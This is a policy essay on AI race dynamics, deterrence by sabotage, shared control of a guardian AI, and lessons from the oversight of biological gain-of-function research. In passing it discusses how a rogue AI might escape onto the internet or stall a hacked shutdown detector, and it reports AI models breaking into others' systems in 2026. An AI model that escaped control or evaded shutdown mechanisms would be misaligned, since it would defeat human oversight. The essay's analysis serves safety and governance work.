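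Suppose that no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. They all choose the same $s$ and each wins with probability $1/n$. Now one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$:

- Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $s - s(1-e) = se$ on average, so it gains $\varepsilon s e/\mu$.
- It would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by $\varepsilon$. This costs it $\varepsilon/n$.

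Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n},$$

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With $\mu$ set at 0.5, the model gives these results:

| Enmity $e$ | Safety chosen by each of two teams | Chance of disaster, two teams | Same, if both teams know both abilities | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
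| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0% | 42% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 75% | 83% | 90% |

Each time the loser's loss doubles, the two teams halve their precautions. At the highest enmity, each team's average result is $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$, compared with 0.5 if both had kept to total safety. But a team that returned to total safety alone would never win, because its rival's head start of 0.75 is larger than any possible difference in ability.

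The fourth column gives a reason to doubt that inspections will calm a race. When both sides know who is ahead and by how much, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by $e$. A lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.4 when $e$ is 0.25, but only 0.1 when $e$ is 1. However, the teams in the model cannot make agreements or punish cheating, which are the main reasons to want inspections.

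Nobody has measured $e$ or $\mu$, and no real developer can guarantee safety just by slowing down, so the percentages mean little. But the direction of the effect seems right. A project that could credibly promise to leave its rivals something worth having would make the race safer for everyone, including itself.

### Whether restraint is rational

Some researchers think states are not stuck in this kind of race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) draws on work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, who describe the race as a trust dilemma. Unlike a player in Herd's Prisoner's Dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too, because racing makes war and loss of control more likely. If winning would do more harm than good, each side needs little persuading to hold back once it is reassured that the other will.

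*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, and uses nuclear weapons as a comparison. Let $\pi$ be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, and $D$ the damage from retaliation if it does not. Leaving out a fixed cost, striking first pays only if the prize is larger than

$$V^* = \frac{(1-\pi)\,D}{\pi}.$$

If $\pi$ is 0.5 and $D$ is 100, the prize has to exceed 100. If retaliation would do twice the damage, the prize has to exceed 200. If $D$ is still 100 but the strike has only a 10% chance of success, it has to exceed 900. The horror of nuclear war therefore makes waiting attractive. The paper argues that there is no such second strike in a race to build artificial general intelligence. A player who waits is just as exposed to a catastrophe, because the other player carries on. The damage then counts equally against both choices,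 so it does not affect the decision, however large it is.

Which model fits depends on whether one side's restraint affects what the other does. The pessimistic model is roughly right if China would continue regardless of an American pause, but the trust dilemma is a better description if China would stop once it could see that the Americans had stopped. Inspections that both sides trust could therefore move them from the first situation to the second.

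### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that fears a rival's AI could also threaten to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect any state that bids aggressively for sole control of advanced AI to face preventive sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that rivals have reason to sabotage a state's attempt to build superintelligence. A state with the only superintelligence might invent weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, and an American promise to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia. Rivals also have the means to interfere, because leading AI projects need enormous data centres that are hard to bury, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.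 Sabotage could begin in secret and escalate to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes and wider hostilities, and the other side could back down at each stage.

A laboratory planning to shut down every other AI project would be an obvious target, even if its intentions were good. Its rivals could not check its motives, and its guardian AI would look to them much like a bid for world domination.

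The proposal also includes ways to keep the threats from escalating. States would tell each other what would provoke sabotage, build data centres far from cities, avoid protecting them in ways that look like preparation for a breakout, and accept inspections, eventually with help from AI. The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AIs design their own successors without human involvement.

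That trigger is hard to see from abroad. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds the most trouble with detection. AI does a little more of the research each year, so a state could approach the forbidden point in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. By the time full automation was obvious, there might be very little time to respond. Inspections would help. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to win access for inspectors, but MIRI points out that a state can't convincingly threaten to punish what it can't yet detect.

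Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes how a country could misjudge a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and sabotage China's AI work. Or it might count chips carefully and miss a better algorithm, much as the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025. If each side knows that the other may attack on a false alarm, both have a reason to attack first. Spying makes this worse, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal the technology too.

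Sabotage may also fail to stop anything. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other and both continued, but more slowly.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a simpler problem. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, and it would lose about the same if it refused and its rival sabotaged the project, so it may as well try. Suppose that the prize is worth 100, the project costs 5, and sabotage succeeds 90% of the time. Trying is worth $0.1 \times 100 - 5 = 5$ on average, while giving in is worth 0. To deter the project, the rival would have to impose a further loss of about 6 whenever the sabotage succeeded.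 If the prize were worth 1,000, that loss would have to be about 106. Deterring a state from pursuing a prize as large as control over all future AI may therefore require threats against much more than data centres, and those are the threats most likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the grid. They expect a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, to take months or years, which leaves time to act. They also think that slowing a reckless project is worthwhile even if nobody can stop it. In their view, many complaints about their proposal actually apply to racing to superintelligence, which would tempt states into sabotage even without the proposal.

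It would be hard to deny that last point entirely, but it supports a prediction better than a policy.

 

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts even the prediction, because AI sabotage lacks the clear limits, visibility and reliable retaliation that made nuclear deterrence work.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see reasons to doubt that states would attack a rival over its AI development. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion could frighten a government at least as much. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan,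 where China and the United States already risk a conflict.

The threat may also become more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles will be the only deterrent left. A state would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other countries can detect these activities more easily and would have more time to respond. But everyone would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, including countries that would have used it safely.

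### Spreading the work among many institutions

Critch thinks humanity should have devices that can destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet, but he objects to AI developers being the ones who plan to build them. His pivotal process would keep any one developer from using the whole system against its competitors.

Readers of *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argued about whether a rogue AI could hack such a system. One pointed out that engineers can already build computers that are extremely hard to attack. These computers run fixed code, accept very few inputs, and run in groups of three that compare results, so a fault in one doesn't matter. Another replied that this might work for the device that shuts a computer down, but not for the software that decides when to. To recognise a rogue AI, that software has to take in huge amounts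 of information from unsafe computers and accept frequent updates. A rogue AI would only have to stop it from triggering a shutdown for long enough to move somewhere the devices could not reach.

This suggests separating the detector from the trigger and having people decide whether to act on a detection. Human review would slow the system, but a hacked detector could not set off the trigger by itself.

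*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) also proposes spreading out the research, through a network of laboratories in several democracies whose only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AIs. Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, regards the network as a second line of defence, because some countries will regulate AI badly and some criminals will ignore the rules. The laboratories would be non-profit and mostly publicly funded, but independent of any government. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set common safety standards and might pool their computing power.

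The laboratories would share their progress with each other and hide much of it from everyone else, so that a rogue AI could not study the defences. If one laboratory created a rogue AI, or its country became a dictatorship, the others would also have AIs of about the same ability because of this sharing. With five equal laboratories, a single failure would leave four against one, which is enough even if defence takes nearly four times the resources of attack. But laboratories that share their methods are more likely to make the same mistakes, and if two failed together, the ratio would be only three to two.

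Bengio wants the defensive AIs to be more intelligent than any rogue AI, which he expects somebody to build from the latest published research. That expectation now looks optimistic. The leading companies publish less than they did, and some of the AIs that broke into other people's systems in 2026 were those companies' own models. To stay ahead of such models, the network would need a budget comparable to the companies' or access to their work.

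The secrecy would also worry countries outside the network. The Chinese government might see an alliance of democracies secretly building the strongest AI in the world, with a written promise not to misuse it. Bengio expects the laboratories to work closely with their members' national-security agencies, which could make that promise less convincing. Letting outsiders inspect how the laboratories use their AI, without showing them how it works, might help. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) stresses that the risks are global and calls for the world to manage advanced AI as a global public good. That aim is hard to reconcile with a network that leaves out China, one of the two leading AI powers.

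### An agreed halt under joint control

Rivals could instead agree to stop, and use a jointly controlled AI to find anyone who cheats. This removes much of the enmity in the race model, because no member controls the others' projects. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary states would reject a voluntary halt unless they had a strong way to detect and stop violations. Inspectors, meters and an AI that can read secret files without revealing them could do much of the detecting. Sharing the power to stop violations is harder, because the members have to decide who can give the order.

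Suppose five states control the system. Each honest state misjudges a case 10% of the time, independently of the others, and a cheating state always votes against action.

| Votes needed to act | Chance of acting against an innocent project | Chance of acting against a cheating member |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 99.99% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 95% |
| All five | 0.001% | 0% |

If five states shared control of such an AI and any one of them could order it to act, each would have a weapon it could use alone, while a rule that all five must agree would let a state that was cheating veto action against itself. A majority rule handles both problems well, but only if the votes are independent. States that all relied on the same AI's report would tend to make the same mistakes, and if the five were split between two military alliances, each alliance would probably vote as a bloc. Each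 state would therefore need its own experts and some evidence that didn't come from the shared AI. Even then, a vote would not make it safe to use force against a member with nuclear weapons.

A halt that begins with chips would require less of the AI than one that begins with dangerous models. But it would require more of governments, which would have to give up valuable technology before anyone could prove it was dangerous.

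### What governments and companies did in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. This was the easiest step to take alone, whereas a company that slows down by itself risks losing its lead. The race model suggests why few would volunteer to slow down.

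Other leaders were less keen. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns. President Trump signed the voluntary White House accord with six technology companies, but the Associated Press reported that he also vowed never to "stifle" AI. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to a declaration that $e$ is high. They do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it into doing so.

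Axios reported that after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could prevent some of the mistakes that Arnold fears, since a government alarmed by a chip purchase could ask about it before reacting. But it doesn't limit what either side may build or give either side a way to check the other's answers.

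### Pressure from inside the winning project

Even a guardian AI that ended all outside competition might not give its owners much time. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, Cederborg deliberately makes generous assumptions. A group that has been enhancing its own intelligence, one generation at a time, builds a limited AI that copies its members into computers, keeps them sane and gives them unlimited time to work, safe from every rival. A majority of members can take away another member's vote or launch a sovereign AI that will run the world. They already have a popular design for that AI and plan to study it for a very long time before deciding.

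Then the newest generation, who are the cleverest people alive, realise that the latest enhancement has changed their values. The other generations could discover this at any moment and remove the newest generation's votes. If the newest generation waits, it will lose all influence over the sovereign AI, so it has a strong reason to persuade everyone to launch the AI now. It may well succeed, because a method that selects people for coming up with important new ideas probably also selects for persuasiveness.

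In Cederborg's other example, which needs no enhanced humans, ordinary citizens control the limited AI, and launching a sovereign AI takes two thirds of the vote. If 70% of citizens favour one design and that share falls by one percentage point a year, its supporters have a little over three years before they lose the power to launch it. They may prefer a risky launch to letting people with different values decide the future.

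A design for shared control could have a dangerous flaw that nobody has noticed. One well-known proposal, Parliamentarian CEV, would have an AI act on what humanity would want on reflection, with something like a parliament to settle disagreements. According to Cederborg, the proposal gives extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and the more harm they want to do, the greater their advantage. It was public for years before anyone noticed this. People clever enough to make an AI pursue a chosen goal might still overlook such a flaw, because carrying out a plan and predicting its effects on the world are different skills.

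One reader objected that an act which doesn't give people ample time is not a pivotal act. Cederborg replied that his limited AI fits Arbital's own example of researchers copied into computers, and that it does remove every outside threat. The disagreement is partly about how to define the term, but it also shows that many plans for a guardian AI assume people will use the time well. Like companies and states, factions inside the winning project can race each other because whoever loses may never get another chance.

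Cederborg's remedy is to start looking for flaws in proposed goals now, while nobody can carry them out. It would also help if the limited AI refused to launch anything before a fixed date, regardless of the vote. The faction with changed values would then gain nothing by hurrying, though it would still have strong reasons to hide.

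## How biology has overseen dangerous research

Rules for stopping dangerous AI projects have almost no track record, but biologists have spent over fifty years trying to control experiments that might cause an epidemic, using pauses, committees, lists, secrecy and funding bans. They use the term "dual-use research of concern" for legitimate life-science research whose results somebody could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The fiercest disputes are about gain-of-function research that makes a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly.

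### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of work: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. The letter was not binding, but Western laboratories seem to have respected it.

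Seven months later about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few remained off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these rules into guidelines for the institutions it supported.

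No recombinant organism is known to have caused an epidemic, and NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years. This does not prove the precautions prevented anything, because most of the experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared. Asilomar's organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union, which had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, was starting a secret weapons programme at the time that would use the same techniques.

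### The bird flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic and which mutations to watch for in the wild.

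The US government's biosecurity advisers examined the work only after the teams had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the advisers recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods, but could not require this. The next month, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they later extended to about a year. Meanwhile, the advisers read revised versions of the papers and reversed their recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both journals published the papers in full. Nobody had found a workable way to share the methods only with the scientists and health officials who needed them.

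Publication was too late for the main check, because the viruses already existed and dozens of people knew how to make them. A government can require a review before an experiment begins. In 2004 the Fink Report, from the US National Academies, listed kinds of experiment that deserved one. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, calls the report "excellent yet neglected". The US government did not order such reviews until March 2012, when it required them for federally funded work that combined one of seven kinds of experiment with one of 15 named agents and toxins.

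AI developers have the same timing problem. If they wait until a model is finished to test it for a dangerous capability, somebody can already steal the weights.

### The funding pause and its replacement

Three mishaps in American government laboratories revived the argument in 2014. One laboratory sent out anthrax that might still have been alive, another shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox. In October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It could only ask researchers who did not need new federal money to pause their work.

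In many cases, NIH also decided whether the pause covered projects it was funding. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes one such decision using emails the group obtained. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute concerned, told Congress that the Wuhan experiments did not meet the agency's definition. Some of the hybrid viruses in those experiments later proved more infectious and more harmful in mice with human genes, and critics disputed his testimony. The viruses were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have become it, but the episode damaged trust in NIH's judgement of its own projects.

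The pause ended in December 2017, when a review process called P3CO replaced it. If an agency expected a proposed project to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, it had to send the proposal to a committee in the Department of Health and Human Services before funding it. The committee reviewed only a handful of projects over the following years, and the department did not name the reviewers. The first projects the committee approved included new flu studies by Fouchier and Kawaoka. The committee examined the proposals it received closely, but did nothing about those that agencies should have referred and didn't.

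### American policy from 2024 to December 2026

In May 2024 the Biden administration merged the dual-use and pandemic-pathogen rules into what NIH's *News & Announcements* calls a unified framework for federally funded work. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. COGR, an association of research universities, warned its members that they would have to review some toxin research that had been exempt because it used only small amounts.

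On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. NIH (2025) rescinded its instructions for applying the old policy, and by June it was ending or suspending funding for work it considered dangerous. The new rules were due within a few months, but in September Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding some risky virus research.

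The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), has the date 20 July 2026, over fourteen months after the order. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by results. The work must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and must also be capable of causing serious harm to society. Research that only might have such an outcome can still get money, after several steps:

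1. The lead researcher assesses the proposal and attests in writing whether it could fall under the definition.
2. If it could, a committee of at least five experts at the researcher's institution helps to write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for keeping the work within the rules.
3. A single independent review board for the whole government makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
4. The funding agency makes the decision.
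5. The institution checks the project at least once a year. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher has to stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

Breaking the rules can cost an institution its current federal funding and make it ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years.

As of December 2026, the ban is in force, but the process for handling borderline research does not yet seem to be operating. Agencies had until 18 October to create the review board and until 17 November to issue their guidance. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension that began with the executive order will end only when both exist. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still describes the flagged projects as paused. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries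 up to 16 November, includes no guidance from NIH, and the government does not appear to have named the board's members. The temporary suspension has therefore lasted about 19 months.

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), his statement as NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya presents the ban as protection for American lives. Many infectious-disease researchers disagree. The American Society for Microbiology has warned that the restrictions could weaken the response to outbreaks, according to *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* in Healthcare Purchasing News. The benefits of the research are hard to establish. GAO, Congress's audit office, finds in *High Risk Research* (2026) that work of this kind has advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread. Wain-Hobson accepts the value of studying natural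 viruses, but in *Headwinds and harm* he challenges the policy's critics to name one diagnostic, drug or vaccine that came from making a virus more dangerous.

Both American pauses began quickly, but replacing them took a long time. A government that halts AI projects should decide beforehand how a safe project can restart. Otherwise, the halt may continue mainly because the replacement policy is unfinished.

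### Lists miss what is new

The rules differ in which experiments they cover, who must follow them, and who decides whether they apply. The table includes the select agent rules, which require anyone in the United States who keeps a listed pathogen or toxin to register with the government.

| Rule | What it covers | Who has to obey | Who decides whether it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of 1974 | Two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment | Nobody | Each scientist |
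| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Recombinant DNA | Institutions with NIH support | Researchers and local committees |
| Dual-use policy, 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 agents | Federally funded projects | Funding agencies, later also institutions |
| Funding pause, 2014 | More dangerous influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Projects seeking federal money | Funding agencies |
| P3CO, 2017 | Enhanced pandemic pathogens | Projects funded by the health department | The funding agency, then a department committee |
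| Policy of 2026 | Seven outcomes, with any agent | Institutions with federal life-science money | Researchers and institutions, then an outside board |
| Select agent rules | Keeping a listed agent | Everyone in the country | The government, through its list |

The 2012 policy is good evidence against lists. It covered highly pathogenic bird flu, which had just been the subject of a public argument, but no coronaviruses, although SARS had killed nearly 800 people less than ten years earlier. It also left out horsepox, a relative of smallpox that seemed to be extinct. In 2018 a Canadian team reported rebuilding horsepox from pieces of DNA ordered by post. Horsepox is not a serious danger to people, but somebody could use similar methods to rebuild smallpox.

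The 1976 guidelines had a different gap. They applied only to research that used a particular technique, so they didn't cover a laboratory that grew a dangerous natural virus without altering its genes. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending them to all biohazards. A comparison by NIH (2026) shows that the new version, which is still a draft, would cover natural agents that cause human disease, as well as toxins and prions.

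The July policy avoids much of this by defining danger through outcomes. It covers mirror organisms, hypothetical cells built from mirror images of the usual molecules, which could not appear on a list of known pathogens. Wain-Hobson welcomes the change because lists cannot anticipate everything biologists will think of. He also points out that the policy would have prohibited Fouchier's and Kawaoka's bird flu experiments.

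But a laboratory can easily check whether its virus is on a list, whereas experts may disagree about whether an experiment has a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome (banned) or "could potentially" have one (allowed after review). The health department's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, promises "a single, clear standard", but even some scientists who want tighter regulation find the wording vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends defined criteria that both experts and AI systems could apply.

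Like a pathogen list, a compute threshold or a list of named AI capabilities is easy to apply but goes out of date. It is probably safest to combine automatic coverage for anything on the list with a duty to report anything else that could have the same effects.

Regulators can also decide in advance which developments should prompt another review. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) describes a National Academies proposal to do this for AI tools in biology. If somebody collects data that link viral sequences to severe disease, for example, officials should test whether AI models can design more harmful viruses. If a model can predictably generate a new virus that replicates, they should assess whether it could help to make a weapon. In September 2025 researchers reported working viruses with genomes written by an AI model, but only a small share of the designs worked, and the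 working viruses infect only bacteria. People can therefore argue about whether the second condition has been met, so triggers like this need a numerical threshold.

### Rules that follow public money

Nearly every rule in the table works through research funding. A government can attach conditions to a grant without passing a law, but those conditions don't bind people who don't need grants. Genentech, one of the first genetic-engineering companies, had no legal duty to follow the 1976 guidelines, though it and other companies generally said they would. An American drug company funded the horsepox team, so American funding rules would not have applied to the project even if horsepox had been on the list.

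The 2026 policy narrows this gap. An institution that takes federal life-science money has to evaluate all its life-science research and report dangerous work that others fund. But a company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, and the U.S. Government warns that refusing may affect its eligibility for funding later. The government concedes in a footnote that stopping all such research would take a new law.

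Laws can bind laboratories regardless of who funds them. The select agent rules apply to private laboratories, and violators can go to prison. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, required every laboratory within its limits, including privately funded ones, to follow the NIH guidelines. So the gap in oversight of privately funded research comes from the choice of legal tool and has little to do with biology. The United States still has no rule that combines the reach of the select agent rules with the flexible definition in the 2026 policy.

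This gap would be much wider for AI. Universities do much of the riskiest virus research and depend on grants, but private companies train the most capable AI models and mostly pay for it themselves. A government could attach conditions to its AI purchases, as it does to grants, but a company could give up those contracts. Only a law or control over something every developer needs, such as chips, would reach a company that wants nothing from the government.

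### Institutions that review their own work

Local committees understand the experiments and can visit the laboratory, but they work for the institution that wants the grant. Funding agencies have a similar conflict of interest, since a dangerous project reflects badly on the agency that funded it.

In 2022 a team at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice. The university's own safety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work, but the NIH institute that supported the team first learned of the experiment from news reports. Officials there said they should have had the chance to consider a federal review. The university answered that it had paid for the experiment itself and had no duty to ask. It added that the original virus had killed all the mice. The experiment may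 well have been safe, but the university had decided by itself that the federal government didn't need to look at it.

Several reformers want to take this decision away from the institutions and the funders. *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* (Redfield and Moffit, 2026) proposes giving an independent commission the final say over risky grants. GAO notes that members of both houses of Congress introduced bills for such a board in March 2025. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority*, a white paper by Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025), also favours an independent body.

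The 2026 policy adopts part of this idea. Its review board is independent, but it reviews mainly what researchers, institutions and agencies have flagged. To find the rest, it may audit up to 25% of the cases in which a researcher attested that there was no problem. Suppose that 1,000 researchers do this in a year and 10 of them are wrong. If the board audits a random quarter and always recognises a mistake, any particular mistake has a 75% chance of escaping. The chance that the board finds at least one of the ten is

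$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 94\%.$$

Random audits are therefore a good way to discover that self-review is failing, but they are unlikely to stop a particular dangerous project. A false statement also risks the loss of five years of funding, which should discourage deliberate lies more than honest mistakes.

AI companies mostly test their own models and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. If outside evaluators see only the models a company sends them, they will miss the same cases the review board would. Evaluators should be able to choose what to examine, including models the company uses internally and regards as harmless.

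### Work that moves abroad

A strict national rule can send research to another country. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene could not easily get a laboratory secure enough to meet the American guidelines, so it flew to a British government laboratory at Porton Down. The horsepox project was in Canada, and NIH money supported coronavirus research in Wuhan.

The insulin team left because of a rule at home, but it went to a high-security laboratory and arguably took no extra risk. The Wuhan work was part of an international collaboration, and nobody has shown that American restrictions sent it there. Fouchier worked in the Netherlands, but American officials had some influence over him because NIH funded his work. There is little systematic evidence on how much dangerous research moves because of national rules. Cambridge passed a strict ordinance in 1977 and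 still became one of the largest centres of biotechnology in the world.

The July policy bans federal support for life-science research in "countries of concern" and allows other risky foreign projects only if the oversight there is good enough. This should stop American money from paying for dangerous experiments in those places, but another government could still pay for them, and American officials may then know less about what is happening.

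An AI developer could move abroad more easily than a virologist in some ways, because it can copy code and weights to another country in hours, but its data centres are much harder to move. A national rule on AI would therefore work best if the countries that control the chip supply backed it, so that a developer who left could not get many chips elsewhere.

### When restraint worked

Asilomar is still the best example of scientists limiting their own work, and its circumstances were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew each other. The people who asked for the pause were the ones who would have to stop, including Berg, who had already postponed one of his own experiments. The pause was short and covered only two kinds of work. Nobody yet had a product to sell, and a scientist who ignored the pause would have depended on funders and journals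 run by its supporters.

The 2012 pause in bird flu experiments had much the same advantages, because 39 researchers could speak for most of the field. But it ended without settling whether the experiments should continue, and two years later the government had to intervene.

Biologists' response to mirror organisms may be a more recent success. In December 2024 a large group of scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that nobody should build one, because immune systems might not recognise it. Such cells are probably at least a decade away, so researchers gave up little by abandoning them. By July 2026 the American funding ban covered them.

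AI developers had a similar chance to pause in March 2023, when an open letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. Most signatories did not run such laboratories, and the companies that did were competing for a very valuable market. The history of biology suggests that AI developers are more likely to agree to give up one narrow capability that nobody sells yet than to stop improving their main products.

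Surveys that compare restrictions in several fields generally conclude that governments can slow research but seldom contain it, and that restrictions work best when the research needs scarce physical resources. Nuclear secrecy was feasible in the early Cold War because a few specific facts could save years of work, and a bomb also required large plants that were hard to hide. American controls on cryptography failed because university researchers published the central ideas in the 1970s, banks and internet companies needed strong encryption, and a federal court treated source code as a form of speech in 1996. AI resembles both cases, because large training runs need scarce chips but a better algorithm can spread as easily as an encryption method.

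Even the Asilomar guidelines could not bind a government that wanted weapons. Voluntary restraint among friendly AI companies would not bind a secret state project either, and as in biology, that is where restraint would matter most.

### Biosafety levels and an AI category of dual-use research

AI companies have borrowed one idea from biology. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, a system that grew out of the same thinking as Asilomar. Level 1 is for microbes that don't make healthy adults ill, and requires little more than a sink and good laboratory practice. Level 4 is for agents such as Ebola, and requires airtight suits or sealed cabinets, filtered air and a separate building or zone. In 2023 Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on this system. As a model becomes capable of more serious harm, the company has to protect the model's weights better and do more to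 prevent misuse. In May 2025 it applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make dangerous weapons. Biologists similarly handle an unknown microbe under stricter conditions until they know what it is.

The analogy with biosafety levels is useful because it ties each danger to precautions agreed on in advance. But a biologist usually knows which microbe is involved before choosing a level, whereas an AI developer has to train a model before finding out what it can do. A virus is also meant to stay inside the laboratory, while a company lets millions of people use its model. High containment does not settle whether the work should be done at all. Fouchier and Kawaoka used highly secure laboratories, and their critics still thought the experiments should not have happened. Finally, a company that writes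 its own safety levels is reviewing its own work and can change the levels.

A more ambitious proposal is to treat some AI research as dual-use research of concern. Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis, who study the ethics of technology, have argued for redefining the biological criteria to fit large language models. Developers would then assess certain projects before starting them, explain how they would reduce the risks, and perhaps withhold some results.

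It is hard to decide which AI projects a similar rule should cover. A virologist who wants to make a virus more transmissible has to propose that particular experiment, but training a larger general model may improve its medical advice, its programming and its ability to break into computers all at once. A rule that covered any work with a substantial risk of producing a dangerous capability would cover every frontier training run. It would be more practical to apply the rule to narrower projects, such as training a model specifically on hacking tasks or on pathogen data.

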